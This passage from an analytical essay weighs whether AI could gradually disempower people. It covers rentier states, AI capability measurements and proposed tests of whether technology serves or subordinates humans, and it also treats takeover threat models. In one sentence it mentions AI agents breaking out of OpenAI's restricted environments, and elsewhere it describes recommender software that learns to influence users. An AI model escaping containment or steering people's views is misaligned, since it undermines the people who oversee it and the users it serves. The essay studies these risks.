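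Some early evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might be giving up their own judgement. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The study also suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business even as their work reflects human values less and less, the change could begin while most people still have jobs.

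States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that impoverishes its citizens loses revenue, and one that orders troops against a crowd can't be certain they will obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite units would not storm the parliament building. AI could eventually supply revenue, administration and force. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's position in the extreme case to that of "cattle in an industrial farm".

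Losses in one of these areas make the others harder to defend. In a country where most people had lost their wages to AI and AI companies provided most of the government's revenue, people could vote to tax those companies, but the companies could threaten to move abroad. A boycott would be weak because people would have little money to withhold. Appealing to public opinion would also be hard if the same companies' systems wrote much of what the public read. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence for good, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

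The links between these areas could also help people. A parliament that still answered to voters could redistribute income before the companies became too important to tax, and people with incomes could pay for independent newspapers. The argument holds only if people's influence weakens in all three areas before they use what remains in one to regain it in the others.

### States that don't need their citizens' taxes

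Some governments have got most of their revenue from oil for decades. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a present-day comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This looks wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average and citizens get free schooling and health care. Venezuela fits the claim better, but its government also relied on oil in the 1970s, when the country was much richer.

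It is harder to say whether oil makes governments less responsive. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that those countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from about 1980, after many governments had nationalised their oil. That makes sense, because profits that go to a foreign company can't free a government from relying on taxpayers. But it leaves a much shorter period of evidence, and it is easier to fit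 an explanation to a short period than to a long one.

A field experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested part of the mechanism. The provincial government sent property-tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The economist Jonathan Weigel (2020) found that people there became about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the government. Taxation apparently made people demand more from their government, though we can't tell from this result whether they got more.

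Saudi Arabia's citizens are fairly well provided for but have little political power. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, their government announced about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing, jobs and benefits. Although the government didn't need its citizens' taxes, it needed them not to revolt. AI that could police a country without human officers might remove that reason to be generous too.

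Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This gives some hope that a country with strong institutions could keep them if AI became its main source of revenue. But Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army, so the state still depended on them.

### Could people respond in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. Its rough guess is that they are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The post also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control than they have now. For example, they could ask a trustworthy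 AI adviser whether a proposed law would leave them powerless, and oppose it if so.

Kulveit discusses replies of this kind in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complaining that researchers often accept the argument about the economy but avoid its implications for culture or the state, and that others leave the whole problem for future AI to solve. For instance, an economist who expects the government to share out the income from AI is relying on the government to remain responsive.

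The disagreement depends partly on whose interests an aligned AI serves. Companies and government departments deploy many of the most important systems, and an AI can follow a company's instructions faithfully without doing the public any good. Trustworthy AI advisers would help ordinary people only if they were nearly as capable as the systems working for large organisations, and if people could still act on the advice. Both conditions could be met, but solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't guarantee either.

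Another critic, in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, doubts the starting assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for them to correct mistakes. If institutions don't, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but also less to protect themselves with. The post describes a chain of events that Subramanyam Sahoo proposed in 2026, in which organisations delegate more to AI because people are less efficient, people's abilities then decline, and resistance becomes harder. The Polish colonoscopy study is weak evidence for the loss of ability, and nobody has observed the whole chain.

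Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another kind of slow catastrophe, in which AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived leads to permanent collapse. She calls this the *accumulative* hypothesis. Most discussions of existential risk from AI instead concern a *decisive* event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, forged material has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Unemployment and distrust make it harder for governments to deal with the attacks, and each attack damages trust further.

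In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people suffer because the technological system fails, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the system might run better than ever without them. Backup power and spare parts therefore help with the first scenario by making collapse less likely, but they don't help people the system no longer needs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the same gap in both accounts. Their feedback loops only make things worse, and their societies slide towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. He thinks this is historically implausible, and cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He expects people who depend on the AI industry to form a bloc, and people who have lost out to form a hostile movement. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop differently, so he thinks a single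 worldwide loss of influence is unlikely. The conflict might start well before AI can replace most workers, because people react to what they expect.

One of Jedlička's examples of resistance is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which writers stopped work for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They won because the studios had no other adequate source of scripts. A strike by people whom machines could already replace would put little pressure on anyone. People could still resist by voting or rioting, which don't depend on being useful at work, but they would have to strike while their work was still needed.

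People also disagree over whether gradual disempowerment would be existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), in line with Bostrom's definition, counts a loss of influence as existential only if people have no realistic way ever to reverse it. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls it a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself", arguing that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the world with obedient AI and killed almost everyone else. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt definitions based on humanity's total potential, because they leave out who gets to enjoy it.

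### How replaceable people are in 2026

The research organisation METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

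METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so this test can't show how far the newest models have got. Its January table implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a longer doubling time of 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If a 16-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a 40-hour week in about five months and a 160-hour working month in just over a year.

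Even then, a model that succeeds half the time could not simply replace a worker. If a job consists of five tasks and one failure spoils the result, a model with a 50 per cent chance on each will succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Checking and repeated attempts can raise that rate, but someone has to do the checking. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions and measures of success than many jobs do.

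In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a mistake shared by the models being rated and the models rating them could go unnoticed. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show how many researchers Anthropic could do without.

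People still often intervene in AI agents' work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can finish the technical work and still not do acceptable research.

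All these measures concern work on computers, so they are weak evidence about jobs such as nursing or repairing electrical transformers. People still do most of the physical upkeep of machines. Some programmers may therefore become replaceable years before electricians do. For a time, the people the system still needed could use their bargaining power to help everyone else or only themselves.

### Whether being a well-kept part would be bad

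More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any moment because people want meat and eggs. A 2008 study by Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 British meat chickens close to slaughter, at an average age of 40 days. About 28 per cent walked poorly and 3 per cent could hardly walk. Breeders had selected the birds for rapid growth, and a chicken can gain weight without walking far. Farmers have a strong reason to keep such a bird alive and eating, but a much weaker one to make its life pleasant.

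Male chicks of egg-laying breeds are worse off because they can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries worldwide kill roughly 7 billion a year, usually within a day of hatching. Germany banned the practice from 2022, but the ban gave no one a reason to raise the males, so many hatcheries switched to identifying male embryos and destroying those eggs.

People are harder to treat this way because they can organise, complain and do their work badly on purpose. Many kinds of work also go better when the worker is rested and willing. But farm animals show that a part can be needed, and even numerous, and still have a bad life. How well a part lives depends on which of its needs affect its performance.

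Butler expected domesticated people to live well, and many people might reasonably accept that arrangement. They already give up control for comfort or safety when they board a plane or let a pension fund invest their savings. Someone who has lived through hunger or war might gladly trade political influence for guaranteed security, especially since one vote among millions has very little effect.

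However, passengers can choose another airline next time, and savers can usually sue a fund that cheats them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Even someone who cares only about comfort should worry about this, because people would most need control if those who provided for them no longer had a reason to. The case for giving up control is therefore much better for people who have some other lasting protection than for people who are protected only because the system currently needs them.

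Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, wrote in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and most people don't regard that as bad. But that influence went to other people, many of whom came to live better lives. If AI systems gained the power humanity lost, an impartial observer would need to know whether those systems had lives that could go well.

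In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a future in which people can hire software modules to do their mental work. One module does arithmetic better than its customer, another writes better, and others manage the customer's money and personal decisions. Hiring a module costs less than maintaining the ability oneself, so people who outsource more do better in competition. If people can also alter their minds, they can remove the abilities they no longer use. If the modules are unconscious, this could continue until no conscious experience is left, even as the economy keeps growing.

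Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this with an experiment the biologist Sol Spiegelman published in 1967. Spiegelman gave a virus's RNA everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some copies to a fresh supply. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell or make a protein coat, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 transfers it had lost 83 per cent of its length. Sotala fears that people could similarly lose whatever stops being useful, including much they value. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

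Whether outsourcing would end consciousness depends on what consciousness does. If it helps a mind handle unfamiliar situations, competition might preserve it. If any system that processes information as a brain does is conscious, the modules might be conscious too, though it is unclear whether their experiences would belong to the customer. The life of endless work would remain possible in both cases.

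Bostrom's proposed safeguard is a *singleton*, a single global decision-making authority that could restrain competition. It might be a world government or an AI, and Sotala doubts that either would succeed. A singleton would also have so much power that everyone else would depend on its goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master's. A narrower agreement that protected people's right to keep their own abilities would carry less of that risk, but it would have to include compensation for the income they lost by keeping them.

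## Observations that would tell the two descriptions apart

Two people can agree about every power cut, wage and dismissal at an electricity company and still disagree about whether the grid is its operators' tool or the operators are parts of the grid. If no observation could change either person's mind, they are arguing only about words. There is some reason to suspect that they are, because it is hard to say where a person ends and their equipment begins.

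### Otto's notebook and the wide human

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up its address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga makes the same trip from memory. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he relies on his notebook just as she relies on her memory. They count something outside the head as part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside. It also has to be reliably available, like a calculator its owner always carries.

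In the computer game Tetris, players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so they do part of their problem-solving on the screen.

A sceptic can reverse the principle and insist that whatever we would refuse to call thinking outside the head isn't thinking inside it either. Clark and Chalmers argue for a wider use of "belief" because it explains Otto's behaviour more simply and changes how scientists study the mind, not because people ordinarily use the word that way. The tool and system pictures can reasonably be judged by the same standard.

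Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, widens the concept of humanity in a similar way, and he developed the idea in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). He calls the worldwide network of people, languages, laws, cities and machines the Wide Human. A *wide human* is anything that depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it, so toothbrushes, mobile phones and farm animals all count. A part leaves the network through *disconnection*, when a technical change allows it to function and replicate outside the network.

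Roden thought the AI of 2013 had not disconnected, because people had to build, maintain and power it with their other machines. The AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's restricted environments in 2026 had not disconnected either, because they still ran on chips that people had made. A real disconnection would be easy to recognise in principle, and would show that some machines no longer needed us. But it would not be a test of subordination, because a dairy cow is subordinate to the farm while remaining part of it. Taken literally, Roden's definition of wide humans excludes anyone who depends on the network and contributes nothing, so people whom machines had completely replaced would no longer be wide humans, though they would still be biologically human.

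If machines are parts of an enlarged humanity, then "humanity dominates" and "the technological system dominates" could be two descriptions of the same unit. The fact that people can't live in their present numbers without the electricity grid does nothing to separate them. Roden compares people to the vital organs of cities and financial markets, but one could equally call the grid a vital organ of its customers. An observation supports the system picture over the tool picture only to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

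P(observation | system picture) / P(observation | tool picture)

We would almost certainly depend on the grid under either description, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and this dependence doesn't help us choose between them.

Even if we count Otto's tools as parts of his mind, we can still observe whether his aims depend on them. If he decides he would rather go to the zoo than the museum, he turns to another page of his notebook and goes there. If someone had changed the museum's address to 51st Street, he would have walked to the wrong place, but he would still have wanted to see the exhibition. Now suppose he gets a phone that also suggests outings, and after a year he wants to go only where it suggests. His aims would then depend on the phone in a way they did not depend on the notebook.

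### Conflict: who gives way

Subordination means regularly giving way, so the most direct test is to collect cases in which people wanted one thing and a technological system required another, and count how often people got their way. If the tool description is right, organised people should usually succeed when they are willing to make the necessary sacrifices. If the system description is right, they should usually give way, including the owners and ministers among them.

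Haff's theory can be made to fit any outcome, so anyone testing it has to write down the system's requirements in advance. Donges and colleagues see "at best mixed evidence" that technology develops independently of what people intend. Their examples of the CFC ban and Germany's nuclear closures both support the view of technology as a tool, but refrigerators and power supplies kept working in both cases. A harder test is whether countries or companies refuse a technology when doing so would make them lose ground to rivals, and there the record of pauses and broken promises is less encouraging.

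The count is also easy to bias. Suppose that in 100 conflicts people give way 40 times and get the system changed 60 times. If engineers make 50 of those 60 changes at the design stage, before anyone records a conflict, the record contains only 50 cases, and people gave way in 40 of them. The recorded rate is then 80 per cent, although the true rate is 40 per cent. The recorded rate can also be too low. Residents who expect to be refused may never ask for a later last train, so they appear satisfied and the record omits a case in which people gave way.

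Many apparent conflicts between people and a system are conflicts between groups of people. Some Germans wanted to keep the reactors, so a decision to keep them would not have shown that humanity had given way to a technological system. Publishing the results could also affect later ones. Donges and colleagues point out that theories about society can change how people behave, which can make the theories come true or prove them wrong. For example, officials who read that nobody can stop a technology may stop trying.

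### Intervention: changing one side at a time

Conflicts between what people want and what the system needs are rare and messy. A better test would be to change what people want while the system's needs stay the same, and measure how much the system changes. A second test would change the system's needs, leave people's aims alone, and measure how much people change. The first effect should be much larger if the tool description is right, and the second if the system description is right.

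Stockholm's congestion charge comes fairly close to the first half. The city's roads needed nothing new in 2006, but a political majority wanted less traffic in the centre. Traffic responded each time the charge started or stopped, so the charge was probably the cause.

For decades, many French households have paid less for electricity at night, when nuclear stations had power to spare. Solar panels now produce a surplus around midday, so since November 2025 the network company has been moving some cheap hours to the afternoon, in stages, for about 11 million customers. Households want hot water as much as before, but the grid needs them to heat it at a different time. In many homes the meter switches the water heater on automatically, so the residents don't have to do anything. A family that starts its washing machine by hand during hours that are no longer cheap will have to change its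 habits or pay more.

These examples show influence in both directions, but they don't show which is stronger, because nobody has a common scale for comparing a one-fifth drop in traffic with a household doing its washing at two in the afternoon. The grid also needs flexible customers partly because those customers want cheap, clean power. A cleaner experiment would change a need of the system that is unrelated to serving people, but such needs are hard to find.

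A study can also reach the wrong conclusion if it is too short or starts too late. Parliament and local authorities kept London's electrical systems small for 44 years, so a ten-year study during that period would have found that people's preferences prevailed. If a system gradually changes what people want, as in Winner's reverse adaptation, a survey taken afterwards will find that they want what the system requires.

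### Adaptation: which side designers change

When people and machines fit each other badly, someone has to change one of them. In November 1883 American railways replaced dozens of local times with a few standard zones, because running trains on different clocks was confusing and dangerous. Most towns soon reset their clocks to match, although Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. Programmers have often changed computers to suit people instead. Early users had to learn typed commands, but computers can now accept ordinary speech.

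Sensible designers change either the people or the machine, whichever is cheaper to change, so counting how often each one changes would be misleading. Moving a town's clocks by a few minutes costs very little, and rewriting software can cost less than retraining a million people. The informative cases are those in which designers choose the more expensive change. If they regularly rebuild machines when retraining people would be cheaper, people's comfort must matter in itself, as the tool picture implies. If people regularly have to change even when altering the machine would be cheaper, that supports the system picture. These comparisons should also count harms to the people who change, such as injuries and lost sleep, which a company's accounts may leave out.

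A machine that adapts to people isn't necessarily serving them. An angler changes the bait to suit the fish, but does so to catch them. Finding the purpose of a machine's adaptation requires further experiments.

### Allocation: what the output is for

A system that serves people should deliver much of its output to them. Households consume somewhat more than half of what the world produces, and roughly a quarter goes into investment, such as new factories, roads and machines. In a world like Critch's production web, companies would make more and more for one another while the share going to people shrank.

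Testing whether an economy serves people requires following their consumption over decades, because the share of output invested can't settle the question alone. China invests about two-fifths of its output, around twice the American share, yet Chinese households now consume many times what they did in 1980. Similarly, a farmer can keep a fifth of the harvest for seed and still be farming to feed the family. But if every increase in the harvest went into more seed and the family never ate any better, it would be fair to ask whether they were working for the crop.

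Some consumption is really maintenance. Petrol for driving to work counts as household consumption, though few people buy it for pleasure. In 1972 the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin subtracted items such as commuting and defence when they estimated how much growth had benefited Americans, because they considered these items necessary costs rather than benefits. High spending on what a group consumes also doesn't rule out that the group is subordinate. Feed is usually the largest cost of raising a chicken, so most of the farm's spending goes on things that chickens consume, and the chickens are still subordinate.

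Measuring how much people receive beyond what they need to do their work would help tell the two descriptions apart. If people are parts of a technological system, this surplus should be small, or shrink as machines replace them. If technology is a tool that serves people, the surplus should grow with output and reach people who no longer contribute. Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of their output on public pensions, which is considerable evidence for the tool description at present. But today's pensioners once worked and today's workers expect to retire, so this evidence comes from economies that still need most people's work.

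### Reproduction: whether the combination is copied

If people and machines had become one evolutionary individual, the combination would have to reproduce, vary and pass on its differences as a whole, as Rainey requires. If the machines were still tools, people would have children and machines would be copied separately. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that a transition would be easy to miss, because AI begins as a human product and looks like a tool. An observer should therefore record what people copy together, whatever they call the AI. A copied company of the kind Rainey imagines would be a candidate for such an individual.

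It is also hard to tell whether two branches running identical AI systems are two individuals or one company. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which studies patterns in simple computer-generated worlds, points out that two exact copies can't be told apart by their content. It proposes using interventions to measure how separate they are. In the case of the branches, one could change the first branch's routines and see whether the second branch changes too. If it does, they are still one company, and if it doesn't, they may have become separate lineages.

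Failing this test would count only against a new evolutionary individual, not against subordination.

### A formal test for agents

Most of these tests depend on judging what someone or something is aiming at. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to infer aims from experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy in response to at least one possible change in what its actions bring about.

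Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep switching the heater on when the room was cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the new wiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, an AI model that has stopped learning generally isn't an agent, but the process that trained it is.

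Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. If they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three-quarters of the time, it should also choose left, in order to slide right.

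The experimenters can also test whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. They cut off the later effects of a variable and see whether the agent still cares about it. If the mouse got cheese equally often wherever it ended up, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so it wanted to be on the right only for the cheese. Getting the cheese has no later effects in the example, yet the mouse still adjusts to where the cheese is, so getting it is the goal.

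This method can identify software that influences people on purpose, in the limited sense that it adapts to how its actions affect them. Some researchers had proposed making recommendation software safer by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The software would then apparently gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model came from. If developers built it from data on past users, a change in how recommendations influence people would change the predicted clicks, and the software would learn to recommend different things. That would be good evidence that it was influencing people on purpose in this sense.

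The method can be proved to work only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best available policy in every situation and know about each change. The experimenter must also be able to alter how every variable responds to the others.

### A delivery firm under experiment

The table describes three hypothetical experiments at a delivery company whose routing software sends couriers over a steep hill. The hill route takes 20 minutes, and the flat route takes 25. Customers pay extra for speed, so the company earns more from the hill route. In each experiment, everyone knows about the change and has time to respond.

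| Change | Possible response | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay for arrival within a booked hour, so the flat route becomes more profitable | The software keeps using the hill until the company's engineers rewrite it | The software isn't an agent alone, but is part of one together with the people who maintain it |
| The company pays couriers by the hour instead of by the order | Couriers ask for the flat route | The couriers are agents, even if the company refuses |
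| An outside fund guarantees that the company will survive for ten years whatever it earns, and the owners still keep any profit | The owners switch to the flat route | Fear of failure, rather than a wish for more profit, kept couriers on the hill |

If the software learned continuously from profits, it would switch routes by itself in the first experiment and count as an agent, but that would not put it in charge. People reliably count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, including the couriers, who have very little control over their work. A courier could therefore be both an agent and a subordinate part.

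The third experiment tests the two descriptions more directly. If the owners kept using the hill when survival no longer depended on it, they would simply be using software to get more money out of other people's work, which would support the tool description. If they gave it up, competition had been limiting them as well. Owners with guaranteed funding might also give it up out of laziness, so it would help to repeat the experiment with several companies and see whether they became careless about things that don't affect couriers.

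The result depends on which variables the experimenters record. If they record routes and delivery times but forget profits, delivery time will look like the company's final goal, because nothing on the list depends on it. Once they add profit, fast delivery will look like a means to it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, and their method does not choose the variables. Someone who leaves the owners out of the study could therefore attribute the owners' purpose to the "system".

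Kenton and colleagues also describe a person and a robot with exactly the same goal, whose decisions their procedure wrongly treats as belonging to one agent. If the routing software pursued exactly the owners' profit, the procedure would merge the software and the owners, without showing which was the tool. To find out, one would have to change their aims separately. One test would be whether the routes changed when the owners began to care about couriers' injuries. Another would be whether the owners still cared about injuries after engineers had set the software to pursue speed alone and the owners had spent a year looking at charts of delivery times.

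Even a perfect study might leave more than one correct description. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning program in which one component scores the possible actions and another picks the highest-scoring one. The program can be accurately described as two agents or, in less detail, as one. Similarly, an economist can treat the delivery company as one agent competing with others, while a sociologist treats its couriers as hundreds of agents. To that extent, the tool and system descriptions may differ only in their level of detail. But whether the owners would give up the hill is a question of fact at either level.

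### How well a unit's past predicts its future

The system picture also requires the technological system to be a unit. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future. It doesn't need a skin or membrane, or to reproduce, so a company or a city could qualify. They treat individuality as a matter of degree.

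The theory measures information in bits. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss, *H*, is one bit. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. Let *S*ₙ be the state of the candidate unit now, *E*ₙ the state of its surroundings, and *S*ₙ₊₁ the unit's next state. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

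- organismal individuality, *A*\* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ), which is how well the unit's present predicts its future
- colonial individuality, *A* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ | *E*ₙ), which is how much its present adds if we already know its surroundings
- environmental determination, *nC* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *E*ₙ | *S*ₙ), which is how much the surroundings add if we already know the unit.

Suppose a delivery depot and its town are each busy on half of all days and quiet on the rest. In the first three rows of this example, the depot's state is unrelated to the town's state on the same day.

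| The depot tomorrow | *A*\* | *A* | *nC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same as the depot today | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the same as the town today | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes if the town is busy today, and otherwise stays the same | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the same as the depot today, which always matches the town | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the depot carries its own information forward, and in the second it only follows the town. In the third, predicting anything requires knowing both. In the last row, the depot and the town always match, so either one predicts tomorrow perfectly. The two measures of individuality then give opposite results, because *A*\* counts the shared information as the depot's and *A* counts it as the town's. People and their machines have developed together for so long that much of the information about their future is probably shared in this way. If so, observation alone could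 not show which of them it came from.

The size of the unit causes a worse problem. Krakauer and colleagues show that *A*\* and *A* never fall when a unit absorbs some of its surroundings. Humanity together with its machines will therefore always score at least as high as humanity alone, whatever the facts are. Finding a boundary requires a penalty for size. A small penalty would favour the whole technosphere and a large one might favour a single household, so the choice of penalty could decide the answer. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter criterion for groups of species in a modelled ecosystem, and the technosphere could fail it. A group is an individual only if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else would make the prediction worse.

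Passing would show that the technological system was a good unit for making predictions, but not that it dominated anyone. A prison with its inmates and a monastery with its monks may both be highly predictable from one day to the next, but we would still need the conflict test to find out who gives way to whom in each.

### What a whole society would have to supply

Krakauer and colleagues' worked example has one unit and one environment, each with two possible states. A society has far more possible states, and *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that the method needs the joint probabilities of all the system's and environment's variables over time. Ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether energy use rose this year, have 1,024 possible combinations. Yearly statistics since 1850 could cover fewer than 180 of them, even if no combination occurred twice. Daily data would help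 less than their volume suggests, because one day is usually much like the next and the relationships between variables change over the decades.

There are also many possible boundaries. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and its environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty.

Kenton and colleagues' method needs experiments instead of long records, and experiments on a society are even harder to arrange. There is only one worldwide technological system, and nobody can alter how it responds to people while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could experiment on a computer model instead, but when Donges and colleagues reviewed models of the whole Earth in 2017, they found that these hardly represented how technology develops, and that many linked a climate model to an economic one with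 influence running in only one direction. A better model would still contain its builders' assumptions about whether governments can resist competition, which is what we want to find out.

Smaller studies are more practical. Delivery platforms already run experiments on prices and assignments, but they own the data and have little reason to investigate whether their couriers are subordinate. Countries are also putting the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law at different times, so researchers could compare how much the apps change after each country acts. They would have to allow for the possibility that early adopters were already stricter.

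The table sets out the best observations so far for each test.

| Test | Expected on the tool picture | Expected on the system picture | Best available observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Organised people usually get their way if they accept the cost | People give way, including those in charge | Governments banned CFCs and Germany closed its reactors, but Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause | Mixed, and better for the tool picture where substitutes exist |
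| Intervention | The system changes more when people's aims change | People change more when the system's needs change | Stockholm's traffic followed a political decision, and French cheap-rate hours followed the output of solar panels | Influence runs both ways; relative strength not measured |
| Adaptation | Designers alter machines even when altering people would be cheaper | People have to change even when altering machines would be cheaper | American towns adopted railway time, and programmers taught computers to accept speech | Not measured, because these cases lack a comparison of costs |
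| Allocation | People's surplus grows with output and reaches those who no longer work | People receive little beyond what they need to function | Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of output on public pensions | Favours the tool picture while most people are still needed |
| Reproduction | People and machines are copied separately | Combinations are copied whole, with their differences | Companies copy AI models, but people have children independently of them | Against a new evolutionary individual at present; no bearing on other kinds of subordination |
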